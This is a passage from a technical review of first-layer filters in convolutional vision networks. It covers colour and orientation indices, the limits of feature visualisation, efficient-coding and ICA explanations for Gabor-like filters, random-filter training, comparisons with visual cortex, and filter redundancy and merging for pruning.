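A grey filter has three identical sheets, so r = 1 and the index is 0. In a red-green opponent filter, the green sheet is the negative of the red one, so r = −1 and the index is 1, whatever the blue sheet contains. If one or two sheets are flat, some correlations are undefined, and Tamura sets the index to 1. Filters without structure get no index. One of Tamura's trained AlexNets, which he had split into two streams, had 11 such filters out of 128.

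Rafegas and colleagues start from the averaged patches instead. They plot the colours of all the pixels in a space where one axis is brightness and the others are colour contrasts, and find the direction in which the colours vary most. Their index is the angle between this direction and the brightness axis, divided by 90 degrees. It is 0 for an average that varies only from black to white and 1 for one that varies only in hue. Pixels on which the patches agree get more weight. If the patches have the same shape in different colours, the average is greyish and the index is low.

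By this measure, about 40% of VGG-M's first-layer filters (roughly 38 of 96) are colour-selective. The share is about 30% in the second layer and about 20% in the deeper layers.

One can also compare a unit's responses to colour photographs and to greyscale copies of them. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) applied this test to VGG-19 and AlexNet in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*. They averaged each unit's activation over all positions and colour images, then subtracted the average for the greyscale copies. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the absolute difference was more than twice the standard deviation of the differences in its layer. The share of colour-sensitive units was 7.1% and varied little between layers.

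Some of the gap between 40% and 7.1% follows from the definition of a colour-sensitive unit. If the differences in a layer centre on zero, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most a quarter of its units can lie two or more standard deviations from zero. The differences nearly centred on zero in the layer that Engilberge and colleagues plotted. If the differences followed a bell curve, the share would be about 4.6% in every layer. The threshold also varies by layer. Average colour sensitivity fell with depth, but the share of colour-sensitive units hardly changed. Averaging over images can also hide colour filters, because a unit whose response rises by 30 with colour in half the photographs and falls by 30 in the other half has an average difference of zero.

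The measures can also give conflicting results for a single filter. In each of the four invented filters below, all pixels in the left half share one set of weights, and all pixels in the right half share another.

| Filter | Left half (red, green, blue) | Right half (red, green, blue) | Colour index | Response to a plain coloured patch | Response to a greyscale edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey edge | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | None | Strong |
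| Blue-yellow edge | −1, −1, 2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | None | None |
| Red-heavy edge | −2, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | None | Strong |
| Red patch | 0.9, −1.1, −0.1 | 1.1, −0.9, 0.1 | 0 | Strong for red | Weak |

The colour index misses the red-heavy edge filter because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall strength of each sheet. That filter responds twice as strongly to a red edge as to a green one of the same size. The index also misses the red patch filter, because a correlation doesn't depend on each sheet's average. All three of that filter's sheets rise slightly from left to right, and the index reflects only this common slope. The example is extreme, and the index works on many real filters. Tamura describes a filter that prefers red and has an index of 0.994.

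Plain coloured patches can miss filters that respond to colour only at an edge, such as one between blue and yellow. Engilberge and colleagues tested colour-sensitive units with 100 uniform images, each in a different hue. Most units had one or two preferred hues, but some didn't respond at all, probably because the images contained no shapes or texture.

Researchers disagree about whether colour matters less in later layers. Rafegas and colleagues and Engilberge and colleagues both found a decline, though Engilberge and colleagues measured it in average sensitivity. *Color for object recognition* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2021) reports high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of three networks. A claim such as "most of the filters that pruning removed were colour filters" therefore needs a measure of what counts as a colour filter, and that measure must also apply to the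 filters that remain.

### Measuring orientation

Tamura's orientation index uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a filter as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own direction, spatial frequency and amplitude. It takes the colour sheet with the largest amplitudes, adds up the amplitudes within 15 degrees of the strongest direction (P), does the same for the direction at right angles to it (O), and computes

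orientation index = (P − O) / (P + O).

A round blob has equal amplitudes in both directions and scores 0, while a filter with all its amplitude in one direction scores 1. One of Tamura's filters, with slanted stripes and a colour index of only 0.001, scores 0.770, so P is 7.7 times O. The red-preferring filter scores 0.027.

This index also has limitations. A filter with equally strong vertical and horizontal stripes scores 0, the same as a blob. The index uses only one colour sheet, so it doesn't capture stripes that run in a different direction in the other two. Tamura didn't calculate it for a version of VGG because the 3 × 3 filters were too small.

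In the network with 117 usable filters, the two indices had a correlation of −0.57, and the colour index had a correlation of −0.66 with the preferred spatial frequency. All 16 networks showed the same tendencies. Colour filters thus tend to be coarse and weakly oriented, but a few filters score high on both indices, such as one with horizontal stripes in yellow and blue.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu sorted AlexNet's filters by eye, which is difficult when a filter responds to both edges and colour, because each filter has to go into one group. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a first-layer filter is a weighted sum of red, green and blue values, so it is likely to learn an edge in certain colours instead of edges in general. Two people may disagree about whether such a filter is a tinted edge filter or a colour filter. An index applies the same rule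 to every filter, although someone still has to choose the cut-off.

### How far to trust generated images

Engilberge and colleagues considered studying colour with generated images and similar visualisations, but decided against it after finding that the colours in the images had little to do with the colours that activated the units in practice.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested feature visualisation more systematically. They first showed that one can build a network whose visualisations are misleading. They gave InceptionV1 a small detector that distinguished photographs from generated images with 99.49% accuracy. The network then passed on one unit's response for photographs and another's for generated images, so a unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a donut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer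 lowered top-1 accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people would sabotage a network in this way, so they also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, a generated "cat" image was about as different from cat photographs as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

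This test concerns the last layer, where the correct answer for each unit is known, and it doesn't show that visualisations of early units are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they object that the differences continue into layers that respond to parts of objects.

They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images that excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each, isn't enough to predict its response to any other image, or even whether that response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same holds for a weighted sum of two or more pixels. For example, let pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and take two filters with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both respond most to the patch (1, 1), with an output of 1, and least to (0, 0), with an output of 0. But for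 the patch (1, 0), the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1.

This is harmless for a first-layer filter, because anyone can read the weights. Fixing the patch's length instead of the range of its pixels would also solve the problem, because the best patches would then be proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Neither approach works for deeper units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to get ideas but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, such as looking at real examples.

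Later work has mostly tried to make the images more natural. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a hidden unit, the real images are the patches that excite it most. They give more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, to keep out incidental features such as grass behind an animal. They report that people found the resulting images easier to understand than those from older methods.

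One of those older methods, MACO, gives every image the mix of spatial frequencies of a typical photograph and changes only where the patterns lie. It is a poor choice for early filters because it fixes in advance the spatial frequencies one wants to discover, though it may help with pictures of dogs.

Methods that maximise activation produce extreme images. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts human brain activity. The images they generated for a region that responds to faces drove its predicted activity about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They also found larger and more complex patterns for later visual regions, as expected from neuroscience. The method can therefore recover a broad trend even when its images aren't typical of what a unit receives.

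### Features spread over several filters

All these methods examine one filter at a time, so they can miss features encoded across several filters. Hue is a simple example, since each of AlexNet's first-layer colour units covers a wide range of hues. Suppose that one filter computes red minus green and another computes the average of red and green, minus blue. Red (200, 0, 0) gives 200 and 100, orange (200, 100, 0) gives 100 and 150, and yellow (200, 200, 0) gives 0 and 200. The next layer can use the two values together to distinguish orange from red and yellow, although neither filter responds most strongly to orange.

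Sparse autoencoders look for such combinations automatically, by approximating a layer's list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed combination of units, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that combination is present. A sparsity penalty during training keeps most of the fᵢ near zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used them to look for curve detectors. The known detectors in the fifth layer cover many orientations but leave gaps. The autoencoder found combinations of units that respond to curves in several of the missing orientations.

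It also split units that had seemed to respond to unrelated things into separate features. One second-layer unit that the OpenAI researchers could not classify contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The image patches that activate this unit most would be confusing, and neither "colour" nor "edge" would describe it correctly.

Another unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve ones stronger. This suggests that the double-curve feature was a by-product of the method, but also shows that the features found depend on the settings. Gorton looked at examples from ten levels of activation, which guards against the problem of top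 patches, but described the work as a very early report and didn't check systematically how typical the examples were.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extends the work to later layers, using a sparse autoencoder that allows exactly 32 active features at a time. In one of these layers, colour features got much of their strength from units in the branch with 1 × 1 filters. The features did not have to match single units, so colour can be concentrated in one part of a network even where few individual units count as colour-selective.

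One can also measure a whole layer without labelling any of its filters. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) showed five networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, pictures of 50 objects in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation. For each object, they calculated how similar a layer's activations were for each of the 66 pairs of colours, then compared these similarities between objects. In early layers, the similarities were nearly the same for every object, so these layers represented colour almost independently of shape. In later layers, the similarities depended more and more on the object. Removing colour information from early layers could therefore leave shape information largely intact, but later layers that have learned to combine the two might still perform worse without colour.

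## Why do networks learn these filters, and do they need them?

Edge and colour filters reflect regularities that nearly all photographs share. Methods that use no labels can derive both kinds from photographs, and networks trained on random labels still learn a similar mix of spatial frequencies. But not every network needs these filters. Some classify images almost as well when their first layer is fixed at random values, whereas AlexNet loses accuracy.

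### Correlated pixels and whitening

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, because brightness and colour change slowly across most surfaces. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) reports a correlation above 0.5 even between pixels ten positions apart.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2, has a variance of 1.9, and their scaled difference, (a − b)/√2, has a variance of 0.1. The sum and difference are uncorrelated and are the pair's principal components. The sum accounts for 95% of the variance. In larger patches, the principal components are roughly waves of different spatial frequencies, and the lowest frequencies account for most of the variance.

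The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that early vision should remove such redundancy, an idea known as efficient coding. If two cells nearly always respond alike, the second adds little information. Atick and Redlich turned the idea into a calculation in 1990. Chowers and Weiss describe the result as whitening, which divides each component by its standard deviation so that all have the same variance. In the example, whitening multiplies the sum by 0.73 and the difference by 3.16. The difference is a minimal edge filter, so whitening strengthens edges relative to brightness.

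Full whitening would also amplify the finest detail, where a picture contains little signal relative to noise. Atick and Redlich therefore proposed whitening only the components whose variance is well above the noise.

The same arithmetic applies to colour. If a and b are the red and green values of a pixel, their sum measures brightness and their difference measures red-green contrast. Brightness varies much more, so whitening amplifies the colour contrast. Efficient coding is a reason to have colour filters even though colour contrast accounts for little of the variance in photographs.

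### Sparse coding and independent components

Whitening determines how strongly a set of filters should respond to each spatial frequency, but not the shape of any one filter. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, calculated the principal components of 8 × 8 patches from photographs of natural scenes. The components extended across the whole patch, unlike Gabor filters, which are confined to one part of it. Artificial noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies but no real edges gave components that looked identical, so the photographs' components can't have come from edges.

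They then looked for a sparse code, in which a few patterns out of a large set are enough to describe any given patch. Each patch I is approximately a sum of patterns φᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and the method chooses both to minimise

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + c Σ log(1 + (aᵢ/σ)²).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch, summed over its pixels. The second term penalises spreading the description over many patterns, and the constants c and σ set its strength and scale. With σ = 1, amounts of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2 = 1.39, whereas amounts of √2 and 0, which have the same sum of squares, give only log 3 = 1.10.

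Olshausen and Field learned 192 patterns from 16 × 16 patches of ten photographs, which they had whitened except at the highest frequencies. After training on about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns covered a small area, had a clear orientation and responded to a limited range of spatial frequencies, much like Gabor filters. They also tested the method on artificial images made of isolated pixels, full-width stripes or Gabor patterns, and each time it recovered the elements used to make the images. The edge-like patterns therefore reflect the photographs and are not built into the method.

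*The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) obtained edge filters by independent component analysis (ICA). One version of ICA looks for a filter w of length 1 whose outputs s = w · x on whitened patches x are as far as possible from a bell curve. A common measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is the average of s⁴ minus 3 when s has a variance of 1, and is zero for a bell curve. If s is 0 for nine patches out of ten and ±√10 for the tenth, its variance is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 10 − 3 = 7. An edge filter's outputs are similar, near zero on smooth surfaces and large at an occasional edge. Mixing many independent components brings the outputs closer to a bell curve, so a filter with very high kurtosis is more likely to have isolated a single component.

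Hoyer and Hyvärinen applied ICA to colour photographs in *Feature extraction from colour and stereo images using ICA* (2000). The resulting features fell into red-green, blue-yellow and bright-dark groups. This resembles the division between colour and black-and-white filters in AlexNet, although ICA uses no labels, has no second layer and is not split between graphics cards.

The account has some gaps. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) notes that estimates of how much more redundancy ICA removes than simple decorrelation does had ranged from insignificant to more than 100%. If the gain is small, removing redundancy is a weak reason to prefer slanted filters. Principal components may also be more like Gabor filters than they seem. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Heidemann that used a bell-shaped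 window to fade image patches towards their edges. Groups of principal components from these patches could together produce Gabor-like filters, although the individual components were not necessarily Gabors.

### The energy profile of a trained first layer

Convolutional networks have no explicit instruction to whiten their input or find a sparse code. They only adjust their weights to predict labels. Chowers and Weiss investigated whether their first layers nevertheless do something similar, using a measure they call the energy profile. For K filters wₖ and the principal components uᵢ of the training patches, it is

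eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

A large eᵢ means the filters as a group respond strongly to component i. For VGG's 3 × 3 filters, the profile has 27 values. It is roughly flat for random initial filters, but in trained networks it is low at both ends and peaks at intermediate frequencies.

The table gives the correlations between profiles, mainly for VGG-11, a VGG network with 11 layers of weights. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs.

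| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| After training and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

A network trained on random labels has nearly the same profile as one trained on correct labels, even though it can only memorise which image has which label. This is evidence against the explanation that profiles are consistent because intermediate frequencies are the most useful for recognising objects. That explanation is based on the fact that very low frequencies often depend on the lighting and very high ones are often noise.

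Chowers and Weiss derived an alternative explanation from a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters and no ReLU, and its prediction is the sum of the filters' outputs, averaged over all positions. Only the average filter matters in such a network. Let m be that filter's weight along one principal component, λ the component's standard deviation in the training patches, and β the covariance between the component and the labels. Leaving out constant factors, each training step with learning rate η replaces m with

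m + η(β − λ²m).

Starting from zero, t steps give

m = β(1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ².

The labels enter only through β. If they have no real relationship with the component, β is a chance correlation, and its typical size is proportional to λ, because a component that varies more also produces larger chance products. Putting λ in place of β gives

e ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ.

The next table works this out for η = 0.1 and three components.

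| Component | λ | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 1 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle frequency | 0.1 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| High frequency | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |

Low frequencies dominate at first because they vary most and so produce the largest gradients. After 1,000 steps, the low-frequency weight has reached its final value, the middle one is about two thirds of the way there, and the high one has hardly grown, so the profile peaks at middle frequencies. With unlimited training, it would approach 1/λ, which is full whitening. Stopping early has much the same effect as Atick and Redlich's allowance for noise.

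The formula fits real networks well. Its correlation with their profiles averaged 0.90 for five ImageNet networks, 0.94 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that fitted best, so some of this agreement comes from that choice. The derivation also assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which isn't true of photographs.

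The correlation between filter outputs ten pixels apart provides a check that doesn't depend on the formula. For random filters, it was more than 0.5, about the same as for the original colour values. Training reduced it to about 0.2, while perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero.

They also tried to break the pattern. First they amplified one principal component in every CIFAR-10 image, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicted. Then they replaced the object labels with ten new ones that depended on how strongly a chosen component was present in each image. For one component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels dropped to about zero. The derivation concerns a component's signed value, while the new labels depended on its strength regardless of sign. The experiment still shows that labels can shape the first layer if they depend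 directly on small patterns, though ordinary object labels hardly do.

### Why the filters look like Gabors

Many different sets of filters have the same energy profile. For example, two filters equal to the components u₁ and u₂ can be rotated into (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The average squared response to each component is ½ before and after, so the profile doesn't change. Adding many waves that line up at only one place produces a localised pattern, so a layer of Gabor filters can have the same profile as a layer of waves that fill the whole patch. The formula therefore accounts for the layer's preference for intermediate frequencies but not for the Gabor shape of individual filters.

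The simple network also can't produce a variety of filters, because every filter receives the same gradient and training adds the same pattern to all of them. If the initial weights were very small, the filters would end up nearly identical. Real networks have ReLUs and later layers that use each filter differently, so their filters can diverge.

ICA may supply the missing part of the explanation, because it picks out one particular rotation of the whitened data. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) compared AlexNet's first-layer filters with those that ICA and principal component analysis find in ImageNet patches. The learned filters resembled the ICA filters and looked quite different from the principal components.

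As three networks trained on ImageNet, the excess kurtosis of their first-layer outputs started near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during this rise and became sharper afterwards. The timing suggests that training finds the same non-Gaussian structure as ICA, but it doesn't show that kurtosis drives the process, because kurtosis would also rise in a network that learned edge filters for some other reason.

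A more direct test is to remove the non-Gaussian structure and keep everything else. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) does this with artificial images, comparing non-Gaussian inputs with a "Gaussian clone", random inputs that have the same average and the same correlations between pixels. Networks learned better-performing representations from the non-Gaussian inputs, so they use more than the correlations between pairs of pixels.

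Finding non-Gaussian directions can take a lot of data. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ examples to find one such direction in artificial data with d dimensions. For d = 363, the number of weights in an AlexNet filter, this is about 17 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, needs only on the order of d², or about 130,000, with the objective smoothed in a way that suits the data. On real ImageNet patches, FastICA also needed only a number of examples proportional to d², which the researchers attribute to photographs being strongly non-Gaussian.

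### How later layers shape the first

The filters a first layer learns depend on the layers after it as well as on image statistics. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) describes an experiment in which AlexNet's first layer trained for 80 passes through the data while the other four convolutional layers kept their random weights. By then the first-layer filters had almost stopped changing. When all five layers trained together for another 120 passes, the first-layer filters improved significantly. The images were the same in both phases, so the improvement must have come from a better training signal. This fits the suspicion that InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messy because too little of the training signal reached them.

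The width of a later layer also affects which filters a network learns. Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2019 that a bottleneck, made by narrowing the second layer to a few filters, can make a network develop centre-surround filters like those of cells in the retina. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) extended this to colour, using 2,490 networks trained in nine settings with different depths and bottleneck widths.

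They classified units by response rather than appearance. A unit is colour-opponent if some hues raise its output above a baseline and others lower it below that baseline. It is spatially opponent if some striped patterns raise its output and others lower it. A unit that responds most strongly to red is colour-opponent only if another hue lowers its output below the baseline.

In networks with a bottleneck, almost all units in the narrow layer became opponent in both senses, while the units in the next layer became non-opponent. Networks without a bottleneck did not show this pattern. Deep networks with a tight bottleneck learned a simple code that contrasts colour channels, whereas shallow networks without one processed colour in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

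Efficient coding is a plausible explanation for why networks learn these filters. Red, green and blue values carry much of the same information, so a layer with only a few maps would waste capacity by passing on all three separately. Harris and colleagues narrowed the layer before training, whereas pruning narrows a layer after its filters have formed, so pruning may leave different filters from those a narrow layer would have learned.

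### Training with random first-layer filters

Chowers and Weiss tested whether networks need learned first-layer filters. They gave the first layer of VGG networks of different depths random weights, froze those weights, and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. Deep networks reached almost the same accuracy and loss as fully trained ones. The difference was larger for shallower networks, which suggests that later layers compensate for the random filters.

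Freezing filters at random values lowers accuracy more when more layers are frozen. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compares CIFAR-10 networks whose convolutional filters are all random with networks whose filters are all learned. With one convolutional layer, accuracy was 66.5% with random filters and 68.1% with learned ones. With three layers, it was 74.8% with random filters and 89.3% with learned ones. Adding the third layer improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in the random networks, compared with 6 points in the learned networks.

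The result for deep VGGs on CIFAR-10 doesn't hold for AlexNet on ImageNet. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found that accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers had random weights, and was close to chance with three or more random layers. They caution that other layer sizes and initial weights might have worked much better.

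In its main experiment, "How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, trained a network on one half, froze its first layer, and trained new later layers on the other half. The resulting network was about as accurate as one trained entirely on the second half, and the same was true when the first two layers were transferred. AlexNet therefore benefits from learned early filters, but it doesn't have to learn them from the classes it will classify.

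Filter size may explain much of the contrast between VGG and AlexNet. If every row of one filter is 2, 1, 0 and every row of another is 1, 1, 1, neither is an edge filter, but subtracting the first from the second gives −1, 0, 1, the edge filter in the earlier example. A later layer can do this subtraction on the filters' outputs, so it can detect edges without changing the first layer.

Weighted sums of random filters can produce any other filter of the same size if there are at least as many random filters as weights in each. VGG's first layer has 64 filters, more than the 27 required, but AlexNet's has only 96 of the 363 required. Weighted sums of 96 random filters can reproduce an average of 96/363, or 26%, of the squared length of a given target filter. AlexNet's split between graphics cards reduces this to 13%, because each second-layer filter receives only 48 maps. These figures are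 rough because ReLUs and pooling interfere with the sums, and later layers can also combine neighbouring positions. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly.

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze random weights in every filter larger than 1 × 1, throughout the network, and trained only the remaining weights. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 and five other networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. In these networks, 1 × 1 layers follow the larger filters and can form weighted sums of the random filters' outputs. ResNet-18, which has no such layers in its main blocks, lost 35 points. A version of ResNet-50 with smaller first-layer filters lost less than the standard version, as one would expect if large random filters are harder to combine into useful ones. Gavrikov and Keuper trained each ImageNet network only once.

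A network with enough random filters can match one with learned filters. A small ResNet modified to have 128 times as many random filters in each layer, followed by a trained 1 × 1 layer, reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. The random filters probably reduced overfitting, because they restrict what the combined filters can become.

In all these experiments, the later layers learned to work with the random filters from the start, whereas pruning removes filters that the later layers have already adapted to. A network may therefore lose accuracy when pruning removes its edge or colour filters, even if it could have learned to work without them.

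### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, also respond to edges at particular angles. This similarity was the original motivation for sparse coding, but the match is imperfect. The patterns that Olshausen and Field found were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* also cites work by Ringach that found important differences between ICA filters and V1 cells in macaques.

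Passi and colleagues extended efficient coding to an 11-layer network in 2026. Each layer applies fixed edge filters, and a 1 × 1 layer then keeps the principal components of the results. 10,000 unlabeled images were enough to train the network. To test its last layer, the researchers showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two other groups of images matched them. People chose correctly 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained with labels on a million images. The experiment shows how much the later layers can learn from image statistics, but it can't explain where edge filters come from, because the researchers built them in.

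Some studies have reported that untrained networks match V1 as well as trained ones, which would suggest that learned filters matter little for the resemblance. Leutenegger (April 2026) reported such a result in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, using brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. For every pair of images, the method measures how much the two activity patterns differ in the brain and how much they differ in the network's first layer. The correlation between the brain's differences and the network's was 0.053 for an untrained network and 0.022 for a trained one.

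*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to how the analysis treats a response pattern that all images share. If this pattern is left in the data, the comparison depends mostly on how strongly each image activates V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. Of 28 ways to analyse the original scans, five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. In a second set of scans, from eight people, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under the standard treatment of the data.

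Leutenegger also used the first-layer outputs to predict the activity at each point in V1. The trained network did better in both sets of scans, but a model that used only brightness and local contrast did better still. On the original scans, its predictions had correlations of 0.08 to 0.11 with the measured activity, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for the trained network. Correlations this low are weak evidence about whether V1 and a trained first layer use the same filters.

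## How many early filters are duplicates?

The first layers of convolutional networks contain few duplicates, if a duplicate is a filter with nearly the same weights as another. Filters with opposite weights are common in AlexNet, but the ReLU gives them different outputs. Many more filters are redundant in the looser sense that a network can lose them and keep most of its accuracy.

### Measuring redundancy

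Researchers call two filters redundant if their weights are nearly the same, if their activation maps are strongly correlated, or if removing one hardly lowers accuracy. A pair can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The usual measure for weights is cosine similarity. For two filters w₁ and w₂, written as lists of numbers, it is

cos = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖‖w₂‖).

The cosine similarity of two filters is 1 if they differ only in scale, 0 if they are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, take a 3×3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, 1 and a second filter that is the same except that its middle row is −2, 0, 2. Their dot product is 8 and their lengths are √6 and √12, so their similarity is 8 / (√6 × √12) ≈ 0.94.

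For activations, subtracting each map's average and then calculating the same quantity over many images gives the correlation between the maps. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses this correlation to choose which two units to merge, and also requires them to be active on nearly the same inputs.

Filters with unrelated weights can have similar activations, because neighbouring pixels are similar. For example, if one filter copies a pixel and another copies the pixel next to it, their weights have a cosine similarity of 0. But if the two pixels have a correlation of 0.9, so do the activation maps. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) trained a network with one layer of 32 filters on handwritten digits from MNIST. The filters' outputs fell into clearer groups than their weights did.

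Canonical correlation compares groups of maps instead of single ones. It takes a weighted sum of the maps in each group, with the weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Suppose a and b are uncorrelated maps with equal variance, and c = a + b. Map c has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, so no two maps look like duplicates. But the canonical correlation between c and the group {a, b} is 1, so the next layer could reconstruct c exactly from a and b.

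### Deleting and merging

Suppose two identical filters both have activation a. A filter in the next layer multiplies the two activations by its weights v₁ and v₂, so they contribute v₁a + v₂a to its sum. Deleting the second filter removes v₂a from the sum. Merging the two into one filter with outgoing weight v₁ + v₂ leaves the sum unchanged. With a = 520, v₁ = 0.3 and v₂ = 0.5, the contribution is 416. Deleting the second filter reduces it to 156, while the merged filter still contributes 0.8 × 520 = 416.

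Deleting a duplicate can therefore hurt accuracy even when merging it with its copy would not, so removal tests don't directly count duplicates. They can also err by flagging a filter that has no duplicate, because deleting it has little effect if it is dead or if the next layer gives it tiny weights. If v₂ = −v₁, the two filters cancel out, so deleting both leaves the sum unchanged, although deleting only one changes it.

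Merging also works for scaled copies. If the second filter's weights and bias are α times the first's, with α above zero, its activation is αa and the merged weight is v₁ + αv₂. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron Merging*, proved that exact merging through a ReLU requires every removed filter to be a positive multiple of one remaining filter, unless its output is always zero. A filter that is the sum of two others therefore can't be merged exactly into them. If those two give −1 and 0.5 before the ReLU, the summed filter outputs 0 after it, but the outputs of the two filters add up to 0.5.

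Normalisation can prevent two filters from being merged exactly even when their weights match. Batch normalisation rescales each map separately, so identical filters can pass on different values. AlexNet divides each map's values by an amount that depends on the filters numbered next to it, and these differ between two copies of a filter. Copies on different graphics cards also feed different second-layer filters, so merging them would require new connections between the cards.

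Kim and colleagues removed half the filters in the first layer and in the last six convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, choosing those with the smallest weights. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 93.70% to 88.70% when they deleted the filters, but only to 93.16% when they merged each one into its most similar remaining filter. Merging helped about as much when they used distance-based pruning, which removes filters that lie close to the others.

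The method accepted any partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, so this result doesn't mean that half the filters had near-copies. Merging can help even when filters are not similar at all. *Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that replacing all the removed filters with their average leaves the layer's weights at least as close to the originals as setting those filters to zero, though it keeps one extra filter. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. Setting both to zero gives a total squared error of 2, while replacing both with (0.5, 0.5) gives 1.

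Saukh and colleagues also compared merging filters with deleting those with the smallest weights, using more than 1,000 trained networks, including ResNet-18s and vision transformers. Merging usually preserved more accuracy. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when they removed few filters or when the network had been trained with certain settings, such as Adam at a very high learning rate.

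Averaging two feature maps that are imperfect copies of each other reduces their variance. If each map has a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the average has a variance of (1 + r)/2, which is 1 for exact copies but 0.75 for r = 0.5. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) found in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress* that this loss of variance harms accuracy, so they rescale the merged outputs.

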